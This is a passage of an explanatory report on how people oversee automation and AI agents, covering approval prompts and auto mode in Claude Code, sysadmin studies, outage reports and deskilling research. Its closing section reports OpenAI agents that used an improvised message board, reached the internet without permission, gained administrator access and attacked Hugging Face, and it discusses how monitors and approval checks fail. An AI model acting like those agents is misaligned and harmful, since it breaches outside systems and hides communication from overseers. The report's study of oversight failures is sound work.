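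Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond to plans, the outlines that Claude Code sometimes presents before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything, but plans are also easier to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another method, while she is unlikely to have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

The testers' results are more informative because the researchers knew which request was harmful. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer gets 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous one about every ten days. If she catches 13.6% of them, she will approve one roughly every 12 days, after reading or clicking through about 1,150 harmless requests. Her approval rate will still be well over 99% if she accepts nearly everything else.

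Many users avoid the requests altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command, and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, for example because they allowed any Python program. Someone who writes such a rule to stop one repetitive question may not realise how much else it permits.

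*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen with agents that use outside tools. A user who is tired of prompts clicks "Always Allow" when the agent requests permission to search a folder of sales documents. The permission covers the search tool rather than the folder, so she has unknowingly allowed the agent to search her whole home directory later without asking again.

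Li and colleagues built software that offers narrower choices, such as permission to search only one folder, and tried it with 16 people. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones with ordinary prompts. The sample was tiny and the researchers were testing their own software, but the result suggests that people can keep control without reading every prompt if designers let them specify what they want to allow.

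### Habituation or sensible trust

Habituation and trust calibration can both reduce checking. Habituation would reduce it with each repetition, whatever the machine's record, whereas people who calibrate their trust would check more when the machine is unreliable, when a mistake would be serious, and after a failure.

The flight simulation is evidence against calibration, since people with the much less reliable constant routine didn't catch a significantly larger share of its failures. Anthropic's test also points towards habituation, because an agent can't become much safer within a single session. But a tester who saw 50 harmless requests in a row could reasonably conclude that fewer than one request in 20 was dangerous, because at a rate of one in 20 such a run would occur less than 8% of the time (0.95^50 = 0.077). She might then check less carefully, though reading a single command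 takes only a few seconds.

Other results are consistent with people adjusting how closely they check to the agent's reliability and the stakes. Anthropic's staff intervened less as the agent succeeded more, and the surveyed developers were more careful with passwords than with internet access. But developers of safety-critical systems, who have the most to lose from a mistake, reported less careful approval than other developers. GitHub reviewers may or may not be adjusting their checking in this way.

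On balance, people seem better at matching their checking to an agent's general record than to the danger of a particular request. That can work for a long time because most requests are harmless. It fails when an unusual request arrives or an update makes a familiar agent less reliable, because someone who no longer reads the requests can't notice the change.

Researchers could separate the explanations by planting faults in agents' work at a known rate and recording how many each reviewer caught over several months. Airport security already does something similar when it inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers caught fewer faults while the rate stayed the same, better code couldn't be the reason. The researchers could then raise the rate for some reviewers and see whether they began to look more closely.

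### When the vendor chooses the default

Until August 2026, a Claude Code user who wanted the agent to work without approval prompts had to change a setting. On 14 August, Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode for individual subscribers on its Pro and Max plans and for customers on its Team plan. People who had already chosen another default might be asked once whether to switch. Auto mode stayed optional at first for large companies and for customers who reach the agent through cloud providers. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for the same three plans.

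Before the change, an inattentive user still got a prompt for each action, even if she clicked through it. Now a classifier designed by Anthropic handles approval unless the user asks to approve actions herself. The answer to "Who must approve it?", one of the five questions about control, therefore changes from the user to the vendor's software without any decision by the user.

The change also makes the data harder to interpret. The earlier rise in automatic approval, from about 20% to over 40% of sessions, reflected users' choices. A further rise after August could simply mean that people left the setting as the vendor had chosen it, so it would not show that they had come to trust the agent more.

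This change is more open than the hidden News Feed filter, because Anthropic published its reasons, shows users a notice and lets them switch modes with a keyboard shortcut. It also adds a check for some people. Auto mode suspends rules that would permit almost any command, so if a user had written such a rule, the classifier now checks commands that previously ran unexamined. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting in a mode that skips permission checks.

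Anthropic supports the change with both the experiment and records of real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

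Anthropic also has commercial reasons for offering auto mode. It says that the mode makes its models more practical to leave running for hours, and that business customers using it produce about 25% more pull requests. Claude Code users were already spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a separate Anthropic analysis, so a little time saved on each prompt adds up. In this case commercial pressure and safety both favored auto mode, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove human checks even when they are worth keeping. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that requiring people to approve every action would lead to rubber-stamping, and they would probably consider an automated check with limits an improvement.

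If 13.6% is anywhere near right, removing the prompts takes away little protection. It has a larger effect on the task left to people. Users normally see prompts for only some of the actions the classifier blocks, although the agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users may take these rarer prompts more seriously because each one signals a possible danger. But when the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous action, no prompt appears, so a user can catch it only by watching the agent work. People in the flight simulation were bad at this kind of monitoring once the automation seemed steady and they had other things to do.

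Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on), which includes the web-shop administrator's servers. But if she has a Team plan and has never changed the setting, her new sessions will start in auto mode. She will follow the advice only if she knows both that auto mode is the default and that Anthropic recommends reviewing these changes herself.

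## How IT and operations workers see automation

Administrators build much of the automation they work with, so it should surprise them less than people who receive a finished system. Researchers began to watch administrators closely in the early 2000s, when computer companies hoped to build self-managing systems.

### Automation as part of the job

*Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, 2004) describes field studies at large computer centres in the United States. Two researchers visited each site for three to five days, usually following one administrator a day, and the team recorded nearly 200 hours of video.

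The administrators wrote their own scripts (short programs) to monitor systems, to repeat one operation on many machines, and to avoid mistakes in tasks with many steps. One had written scripts that collected data from many databases, published the results on web pages and raised an alarm under certain conditions. Barrett and colleagues considered writing scripts a normal part of the work, since no toolmaker can foresee everything an administrator will need.

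The size of the systems helps explain why. In *Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies* (2007), Haber and Bailey reported on 16 visits to six sites. One administrator managed a database with 25,000 tables, another needed 300 to 400 steps to install his most complex web application, and a third regularly had to reset 120 passwords.

Someone who writes a script to do such work knows that a machine now does it. But most of the administrators in the 2004 study had neither the skills nor the time to build all the tools they needed, so many relied on scripts that a colleague had written. *Scripting Practices in Complex Systems Management*, by Kandogan, Maglio and colleagues, describes script-writing as mostly informal and collaborative.

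The researchers watched two database administrators, whom they call Christine and Mike, run into trouble with a script of this kind. Christine had never moved database tables to a new file system, so Mike helped her with the notes and scripts he had used the last time he did it. They rehearsed on test servers and edited the scripts by hand for each one. In the final rehearsal, an editing mistake removed a semicolon and the script failed partway through. Both mistakenly thought it had created a faulty table, and they tried one command after another to delete it. It took them a long time to realise that the table didn't exist.

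### Why administrators trusted the command line

Haber and Bailey also surveyed 101 administrators, recruited through professional organisations, and asked them to compare typed commands with graphical tools, in which people click on menus and icons.

| Quality | Favoured the command line | Favoured graphical tools |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 89% | 5% |
| More reliable | 82% | 5% |
| More trustworthy | 81% | 4% |
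| More robust | 81% | 8% |
| More accurate | 75% | 11% |
| More likeable | 56% | 31% |
| Easier to use | 39% | 47% |

Administrators trusted the command line far more than graphical tools, though more of them found graphical tools easier. The researchers had seen these tools freeze or display old information until someone restarted them. A command window also keeps a history, and administrators often scrolled back through it to see which steps they had completed and what each had produced.

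This survey compared command-line tools with graphical ones, not home-made scripts with packaged products, and vendors supply command-line tools too. Its results still help explain the attachment to scripts, because scripts can run almost every command-line tool but could not run most of the graphical ones.

Velasquez, Weisband and Durcikova (2008), in *Designing Tools for System Administrators*, asked 125 administrators to rate the tool they used most, then tested which features were linked to a high opinion of the tool and its information. Only four had a statistically clear link: accuracy, reliability, credibility and verification. Verification meant information about the outcomes of past actions, which is harder to produce than a list of the actions. Speed had no clear link, but because everyone rated the tool they used most, the study could easily have missed features that all such tools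 share.

These administrators didn't object to automation, but they wanted to be able to check what it had done. They preferred a less convenient tool if it made checking easier.

### A picture pieced together from screens and colleagues

To keep track of a system, an administrator has to know what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers call this situation awareness. None of the administrators in the field studies had it for a whole system. One told Barrett and colleagues that "we are lost" if running a system required understanding all of it.

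Each component came with its own monitoring tool, and no tool covered everything. One administrator spent his own money on a program that searched logs and status pages for signs of failure and emailed or paged him. He told Haber and Bailey that before he installed it, one system had been effectively down for two days without anyone noticing. It was his colleagues' job to notice such failures, but nothing had alerted them to this one.

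Administrators got much of their understanding of their systems by talking to each other. In one two-and-a-half-hour troubleshooting session, an administrator spent 90% of the time communicating with colleagues and 6% gathering information and running commands on the affected system. For risky operations, two database administrators sat at one keyboard and entered a command only when both were satisfied.

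The *STELLA* report (2017) turned observations like these into a general account. David Woods, who had studied automation surprises in aircraft cockpits, edited it after a workshop at which engineers from the online marketplace Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX discussed incidents at their companies. The report describes a "line of representation" between people and the systems they run. The code, servers and networks are below the line, along with the automation that installs and monitors them. Nobody can see any of this directly, so engineers type commands, read displays and infer what is happening.

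Each engineer therefore forms a mental model from a different set of screens and past problems. According to the report, every model is incomplete and partly out of date because the system keeps changing, and engineers often discover their errors only when an incident forces them to compare what they know. The report drew on a few incidents from companies that had volunteered to discuss them, so it explains how experts can be wrong about their own systems but can't show how often this happens.

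In 2004, Barrett and colleagues warned that administrators would watch self-managing systems less as they came to trust them, and that designers would hide details that no longer seemed relevant. Administrators would then have less work on ordinary days but more in a crisis, when they had to step into a complex system in an unexpected state. The researchers suggested that automation only make recommendations at first, and act on its own once administrators were comfortable with its advice. Microsoft now gives customers much the same advice about its Azure agent.

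The field studies also give a reason to read surveys of operators with some caution. Administrators' own accounts of their work didn't always match the videos, and Haber and Bailey concluded that people sometimes don't realise where their time and effort go. Operators could make the same mistake about how much of the work is automated.

### What infrastructure engineers want from AI

Much of the recent evidence comes from surveys. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed 860 Microsoft developers' written answers from July 2025 about where they wanted AI to help and what they didn't want it to handle. Of the 283 who completed the questions on infrastructure and operations, 101 gave substantive answers. They described work full of repetitive chores, such as sorting alerts, and wanted AI to take these over.

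| What they wanted AI to help with | Share of the 101 | What they didn't want it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence about incidents and tuning alerts | 40.6% | Repair live systems, undo releases or change security policies without human oversight |
| Setting up and debugging the process that tests and releases software | 33.7% | Release or approve anything without a person |
| Putting maintenance work in order of priority | 16.8% | Install patches in live systems or hold administrator rights |
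| Sorting customers' support requests | 11.9% | Send replies on its own or make it hard to reach a person |

One respondent wrote, "AI is not a system administrator," and would let it read and send alerts but do nothing else. Respondents also opposed approval processes in which a person rubber-stamps the AI's recommendation, which suggests they had thought about how oversight can fail.

Choudhuri and colleagues report that, across all kinds of development work, developers wanted AI to take over the chores around their craft but never the craft itself, a pattern they call "bounded delegation". They argue that better models are unlikely to move this boundary because developers draw it according to their professional identity and accountability, even for tasks they think AI could do.

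The infrastructure answers only partly support this. One respondent didn't want an agent to repair live systems unsupervised because it would have too little information about their history to make the right decision. This objection is about the agent's ability, and an agent with access to years of repair records might overcome it. Similarly, people who build agents told Pan and colleagues that they restricted their agents because the agents were unreliable. People who withhold access for either reason may grant it later, but those who think a person must answer for every change probably won't.

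The survey may also overstate how firm these limits are. It asked directly what people did not want AI to handle, which encourages every respondent to name something. Fewer than 15% of the developers who received the survey responded. They all worked at one company, and most were not full-time administrators. AI models sorted the answers into themes, although two researchers checked the themes against the original responses.

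A more serious weakness of this boundary is that an assistant could follow the "read and alert" rule and still determine what its users know about an incident, like the web-shop administrator's alert sorter. These engineers want to keep AI from changing live systems, but they most often asked for help with alerts and incidents. They wanted a system that would select the relevant logs, suggest likely causes, and propose changes to alert thresholds.

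Some developers had noticed part of this problem. When asked about code review, they wanted an AI reviewer to list which aspects of a change it had checked, so that people could check the rest. An AI that sorts alerts could similarly list the ones it had held back.

### Managers and engineers

For *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), Catchpoint, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 418 people of all ranks who keep online services running. In July and August 2025, they estimated how much of their work was "toil", the repetitive manual work of keeping a service going. The median estimate was 34%, or nearly 14 hours of a 40-hour week, and a quarter of respondents put it at 50% or more.

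Catchpoint's *SRE Report* (2026) says toil rose from the previous year but doesn't say by how much. A post on the company's blog gives the earlier median as 20%, which would mean a very large rise in one year. But a quarter of the 2026 respondents reported 20% or less, so the post may mistakenly give that figure as the earlier median.

Even if toil rose while companies were adopting AI, machines may still have taken over a growing share of the work, because engineers estimate toil as a share of their own working time. If an agent takes over ten hours of interesting diagnosis each week and leaves an engineer with the form-filling, toil becomes a larger percentage of her work.

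Among respondents whose organisations had adopted AI, 49% said it had reduced toil, 35% saw no change and 16% said it had increased toil. The answers varied with rank, as did people's comfort with AI-generated suggestions during an incident.

| | Individual engineers | Team leads | Managers | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has reduced toil | 38% | 39% | 55% | 60% |
| AI has increased toil | 23% | 29% | 9% | 10% |
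| Comfortable with AI suggestions during incidents | 64% | 63% | 75% | 86% |

The groups are small, perhaps 100 people or fewer each, but chance would not usually produce a 22-point gap between engineers and directors. Catchpoint suggests that both may be right about what they see. Directors get clearer incident reports and shorter meetings, while engineers maintain the new tools, check their output, and clean up when an automated step acts on incomplete data.

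The engineers and directors didn't necessarily work for the same companies, so some of the gap could reflect differences between employers. If the gap does reflect rank, the people with the most authority over automation are the least likely to notice the work it creates. They may extend an agent's permissions because of savings that their engineers don't see. The survey didn't ask who sets those permissions.

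Both groups had limited confidence in their ability to supervise AI. Of all respondents, 13% felt very or extremely confident that they could assess and monitor the reliability of AI components, while 46% had slight confidence or none. Catchpoint, which sells monitoring tools, concludes that companies need better monitoring, but these figures give no sign that operators think they have everything under control.

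Larger surveys of software workers found similar caution in mid-2025. In Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. About three quarters had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring, the part of the job closest to operations. In Google's 2025 DORA survey, 90% of technology workers used AI at work, but only 24% trusted its output a lot or a great deal, and 30% trusted it little or not at all.

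Many people therefore use tools they don't much trust. This can work well if they check the results, but reporting distrust in a survey doesn't prove that they do. The four surveys of attitudes are also more than a year old, and agents have become far more capable since.

### Seventeen weeks on call with an agent

D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed eight engineers who took weekly turns on call for an online data service. They worked for Amazon Web Services and had built the AI agent they studied. The agent read each new ticket, searched the team's runbook (the written instructions for diagnosing and fixing faults), and examined logs. It then posted a diagnosis with recommended actions, and the engineers decided what to do. Half of the agent's first comments arrived within 36 seconds.

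After eight weeks, the researchers also had the agent review each closed ticket, compare its original advice with what the engineers had done, and suggest changes to the runbook. The paper's weekly figures add up to the following totals.

| | First 8 weeks | Next 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average time to close an automatic alarm | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Average time to close a customer's ticket | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
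| Changes to the runbook | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |

D'Antonio and Xie say incidents were resolved faster. Average resolution times fell after the third week of the first period but rose again later, and both kinds of ticket took longer on average in the second period. The study had no comparison team and gives no figures from before the agent was introduced, so it can't show whether the agent saved time. The engineers thought it did and pushed to keep it after the second period, but the paper reports their opinions only briefly.

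The runbook figures matter more for how well people understand their systems. Engineers made fewer runbook changes, in total and per ticket, after the agent began suggesting them. The paper gives 28 changes for the whole study, but that number matches the first period alone. The two periods are also hard to compare because the second was much busier, one incident could generate several tickets, and a more complete runbook needs fewer additions. Still, the suggestions didn't ensure that anyone acted on them. Fixing live problems took priority over updating the runbook, and the authors admit that AI suggestions can't replace a policy that requires or rewards updates.

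The agent relied on the same runbook, so an outdated instruction could mislead both the agent and an engineer who trusted it. Human review caught at least one error, when the agent recommended checking a log file that didn't exist. In another case, the fault was new and the agent retrieved an irrelevant page. An engineer solved the problem by intuition and wrote the missing instructions afterwards.

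D'Antonio and Xie recommend that operators have access to everything the agent can do, and that the runbook describe it, so that an engineer could still do the work by hand if the agent failed. The study didn't test this by switching the agent off, so it is unknown whether the engineers stayed in practice.

### Stated limits and actual permissions

The agents described in published research mostly stay within the limits that the Microsoft engineers wanted. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. They classified each system by what it had done in tests rather than what its designers hoped it would do.

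Fourteen of the systems only advised a person, who judged the advice and carried it out. Six could investigate on their own but not change anything. Two could make changes, but only within tight restrictions. Nobody had tested either one in a controlled comparison on live services, so there was no good evidence that they improved outcomes there.

This doesn't measure what companies use, because Zhao and colleagues excluded products known only from marketing claims, and companies don't always publish what they run. Microsoft's Azure agent, for example, can already act without approval. In the Catchpoint survey, 18% said their organisation had introduced AI agents and another 38% said it planned to within a year, though the question covered agents for any purpose.

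Engineers may also be less strict in practice than in principle, since many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed often approved agents' actions without close review. However, these developers were different people from the engineers who told Microsoft's researchers that AI must not change live systems. To find out whether engineers break their own rules, researchers would have to ask each engineer what an agent is allowed to do and then check the agent's permissions.

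No published survey appears to have asked operators whether machines already control the systems they run. Existing surveys cover trust, comfort, toil and plans. The closest question is Catchpoint's on confidence in monitoring AI, but it excludes automation that doesn't use AI. An operator who distrusts AI may overlook the scaling rules and update services that already make most of the changes to her servers.

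A better survey would ask about particular functions separately. For example, it could ask who made the last ten changes to a service, whether a person approved them, and how the respondent would find out if the backups stopped. The researchers could compare the answers with the service's logs. They could also ask several people on the same team, since the *STELLA* report suggests their answers would differ.

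### Whether operators fail to notice

Most operators seem aware of automation in general. They have written scripts for decades, they complain when AI tools create extra work, and many can say exactly which permissions they would withhold. People who regard automation as their own work have less reason to see it as a loss of control. An administrator who writes a script to reset 120 passwords still sets the goal, chooses the method, and can reread the script if something goes wrong.

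This attitude becomes less accurate as other people and companies supply more of the automation. The person who wrote a script may leave, and her successor will know only that it runs every night. A cloud platform may replace a failed server without telling the customer. If the customer's engineers still think of the whole system as something they built, they may be confident about parts that nobody on the team has ever examined.

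The field studies suggest that operators are most likely to miss automation that has stopped working without raising an alarm. Barrett and colleagues retell the case of an operator who reformatted a backup disk because he knew the system was supposed to have automatic backups and assumed a second backup existed. The second one had failed long before, and nobody had repaired it.

It is harder to tell whether operators notice how much they have automated in total, because nobody has compared their estimates with a log. Administrators' accounts did not match the videos, which suggests that these estimates would also contain errors, but does not show in which direction. Some operators may underestimate what software does because it rarely needs their attention, while others may overestimate it because they remember the week they spent setting it up.

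## Whether operators notice lost control and can take it back

An operator who misjudges how much her software does may still manage well if she can spot its failures and take over the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes both harder. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

### The ironies of automation

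Bainbridge began with designers who consider people unreliable and try to remove them from a system. Designers make mistakes too, and these can become a major source of trouble. They also leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator is expected to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched the process for years may control it like a beginner. When the readings swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last adjustment. She also needs more skill than usual, because she usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong.

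Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Even a skilled operator needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to act quickly doesn't have that time.

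Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, nobody can check each decision as it happens, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

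Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a program on the web-shop administrator's servers gets slower every week, her scaling rule can keep the shop fast by adding servers until it reaches her spending limit. She may not notice the fault until then. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely get to practice responding to alarms. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need to learn general strategies.

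Some operators took manual control on their own, without a training scheme. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

She argues from examples and other people's studies, and parts of her argument apply to IT better than others. Administrators don't need the manual skill to adjust a valve, and they can often undo a change or restart a service, whereas a pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air. But their knowledge of their systems can fade, as a plant operator's can. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology to identify where the ironies persisted.

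### Slower recovery and weaker performance

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge, until the program failed. Those who were less aware of the situation then took longer to make decisions. How much control people had kept over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. According to the abstract, they lost awareness most likely because they had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

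Skills have little time to fade in a laboratory experiment, so a person can be slow to recover even when she still knows how to do the work. A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), tested levels of control between fully manual and fully automatic as a way to keep operators involved.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence from real work. It covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations during the three months before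 the AI was introduced and the three months after.

| | Before AI | After its introduction, AI off | After its introduction, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

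But the centres also became busier after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Doctors might have searched less thoroughly as a result, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the endoscope, the stage at which they look for growths. All the centres used AI in the second period, so the study had no comparison group to show the effect of these changes.

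The last column of the table adds to the doubt. Randomised trials have found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 points, but here doctors with AI found adenomas less often than they had before they ever used it. That difference could be due to chance, or something other than AI, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered detection in the second period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start, which might have happened anyway after an unusually good period.

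In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may have reallocated their skills rather than lost them. A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths might concentrate on exposing every part of the bowel wall. The letter writers consider this shift harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different study, interprets that study's results as reassuring.

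The Polish study is suggestive evidence that performance can suffer when people lose the help of AI. It didn't test whether the doctors noticed the decline, but they would probably have found it hard to. Each did an average of about 34 examinations without AI in the second period, so a fall of 6 percentage points means finding adenomas in about two fewer patients. A doctor who misses an adenoma also doesn't know it was there.

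### Fourteen hours at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing, had a major failure in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. It interrupted Amazon's video and music streaming and severely disrupted the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes what the company's automation did and what engineers had to do themselves.

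The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the addresses of machines. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and changes them too often for people to do it by hand. One program, the Planner, regularly drew up new lists of addresses. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect, so that if one failed, the others could continue.

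On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry in the region, a second Enactor had installed a much newer list there, and the slow one overwrote it. The second Enactor then deleted lists that were far out of date, including the one the slow Enactor had just installed. This left the entry with no addresses, and none of the Enactors could repair it. AWS had added extra Enactors to make the system more resilient, and the fault arose from how two of them interacted.

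| Pacific time | What happened | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's addresses disappeared | Automation |
| 12:38 am | Identified the DNS records as the source | Engineers |
| 1:15 am | Got key internal tools working again with temporary fixes | Engineers |
| 2:25 am | Finished restoring the DNS records | Engineers |
| 4:14 am | Limited new work and restarted parts of the server management system | Engineers |
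| 6:52 am | Detected that health checks were failing | Monitoring software |
| 9:36 am | Switched off the automatic response to failed health checks | Engineers |
| 2:09 pm | Switched it back on | Engineers |

Restoring the records did not end the outage. While DynamoDB was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations of them. It tried to renew these all at once and fell so far behind that they expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before restarts worked, and by 5:28 am the system had registered every server again.

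Automation then made matters worse. Automated health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, wrongly marked working equipment as faulty, and took it out of service. Customers began to see connection errors at 5:30, 82 minutes before AWS's monitoring detected the problem. In Redshift, a data analysis service, software tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but no replacements could start. Operators didn't finish repairing the affected systems until 4:05 am on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

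Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. A designer's error caused the failure, and people working under time pressure in the middle of the night had to handle the part that nobody had automated or written instructions for. But the engineers found the source in 50 minutes and later restored every service, so they hadn't lost the ability to take over. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct them, so it could evidently manage without them for a while. It plans to run new tests of how the server management system recovers, which should give engineers a better-rehearsed procedure next time.

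The customers had fewer options. If the web-shop administrator's servers had been in that region, the ones already running would have kept working, so she might have noticed nothing overnight. When visitors arrived in the morning, her scaling rule could have failed to add servers. Turning off the rule and renting servers by hand wouldn't have helped, because that depended on the same AWS system. Until 2:40 am she couldn't have opened a support request either, because the support site's backup system had switched on as planned but was wrongly blocking customers. The answer to "Who could do the work by hand?" can therefore change even if she has lost no skill.

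### Why incident reports can't give a rate

One outage can't show how often automation causes, worsens or fixes failures. Courtney Nash heads the VOID, which collects public reports of software incidents. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) introduces its subject with the sudden loss of India's vultures, after which carcasses piled up, disease spread, and an estimated 500,000 people died over five years. Like the vultures, people who run a system can do useful work that nobody has listed. Bainbridge pointed out that operators notice odd readings while they control a process manually, so they miss some of them once the control is automated.

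Public reports help find such effects but are a poor way to count them. AWS commits to publishing an account only when a failure has a broad and significant impact on customers, such as the loss of a large share of a service. Suppose automation repairs 990 of 1,000 faults before anyone notices, and people repair the other ten. If the company reports only those ten, people will appear to resolve every incident. If automation caused two of the ten, it will be listed as the cause in 20% of the reports, although those two are only 0.2% of all the faults.

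A faulty backup won't appear in incident reports if nobody has tried to restore it. Bainbridge ran into a similar problem in 1983, when people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it, partly because some kinds of error were more likely to be reported than others. To calculate a real rate, a company would have to compare its incident reports with logs of the repairs its automation made unaided, and regularly test for unnoticed faults.

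### How OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the July breach

OpenAI detected the July breach of Hugging Face six days after it ended, but some of its staff had seen related activity weeks earlier. OpenAI published the dates in a technical report, and Hugging Face gave its own account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The message board remained in use |
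| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, and staff traced the activity to a test of its agents | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that agents had overloaded | OpenAI took the service offline, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It removed the intruder and published an account on 16 July |
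| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity | OpenAI investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face about login details it had found | The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, without knowing whose agents were responsible. An AI model sorted its security signals, and several of them together revealed the intrusion. The web-shop administrator's alerts were sorted by the same kind of software, but here it brought an attack to people's attention. The intruder had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so earlier warnings may have waited for someone to read them. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

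On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem in early July but hadn't grasped how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't recognise the message board's significance at the time, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. As the *STELLA* workshop found at other companies, people knew different parts of what was happening but hadn't yet put them together.

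Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

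Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these warnings as missed. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. The on-call staff on 27 June knew less than their critics do now. If similar alerts are usually harmless, a team that halts a test after each one will get little done. Without knowing how many such alerts OpenAI received, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was careless or a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI had evidence that agents had gained administrator access to the service.

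OpenAI also ran the automated reviewer from its commercial products on records of the attack, and reports that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This suggests that OpenAI could have noticed the attack sooner with tools it already had. Because the test used records of a known attack, it didn't measure how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised on an ordinary day.

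### Twelve weeks until Australia was told

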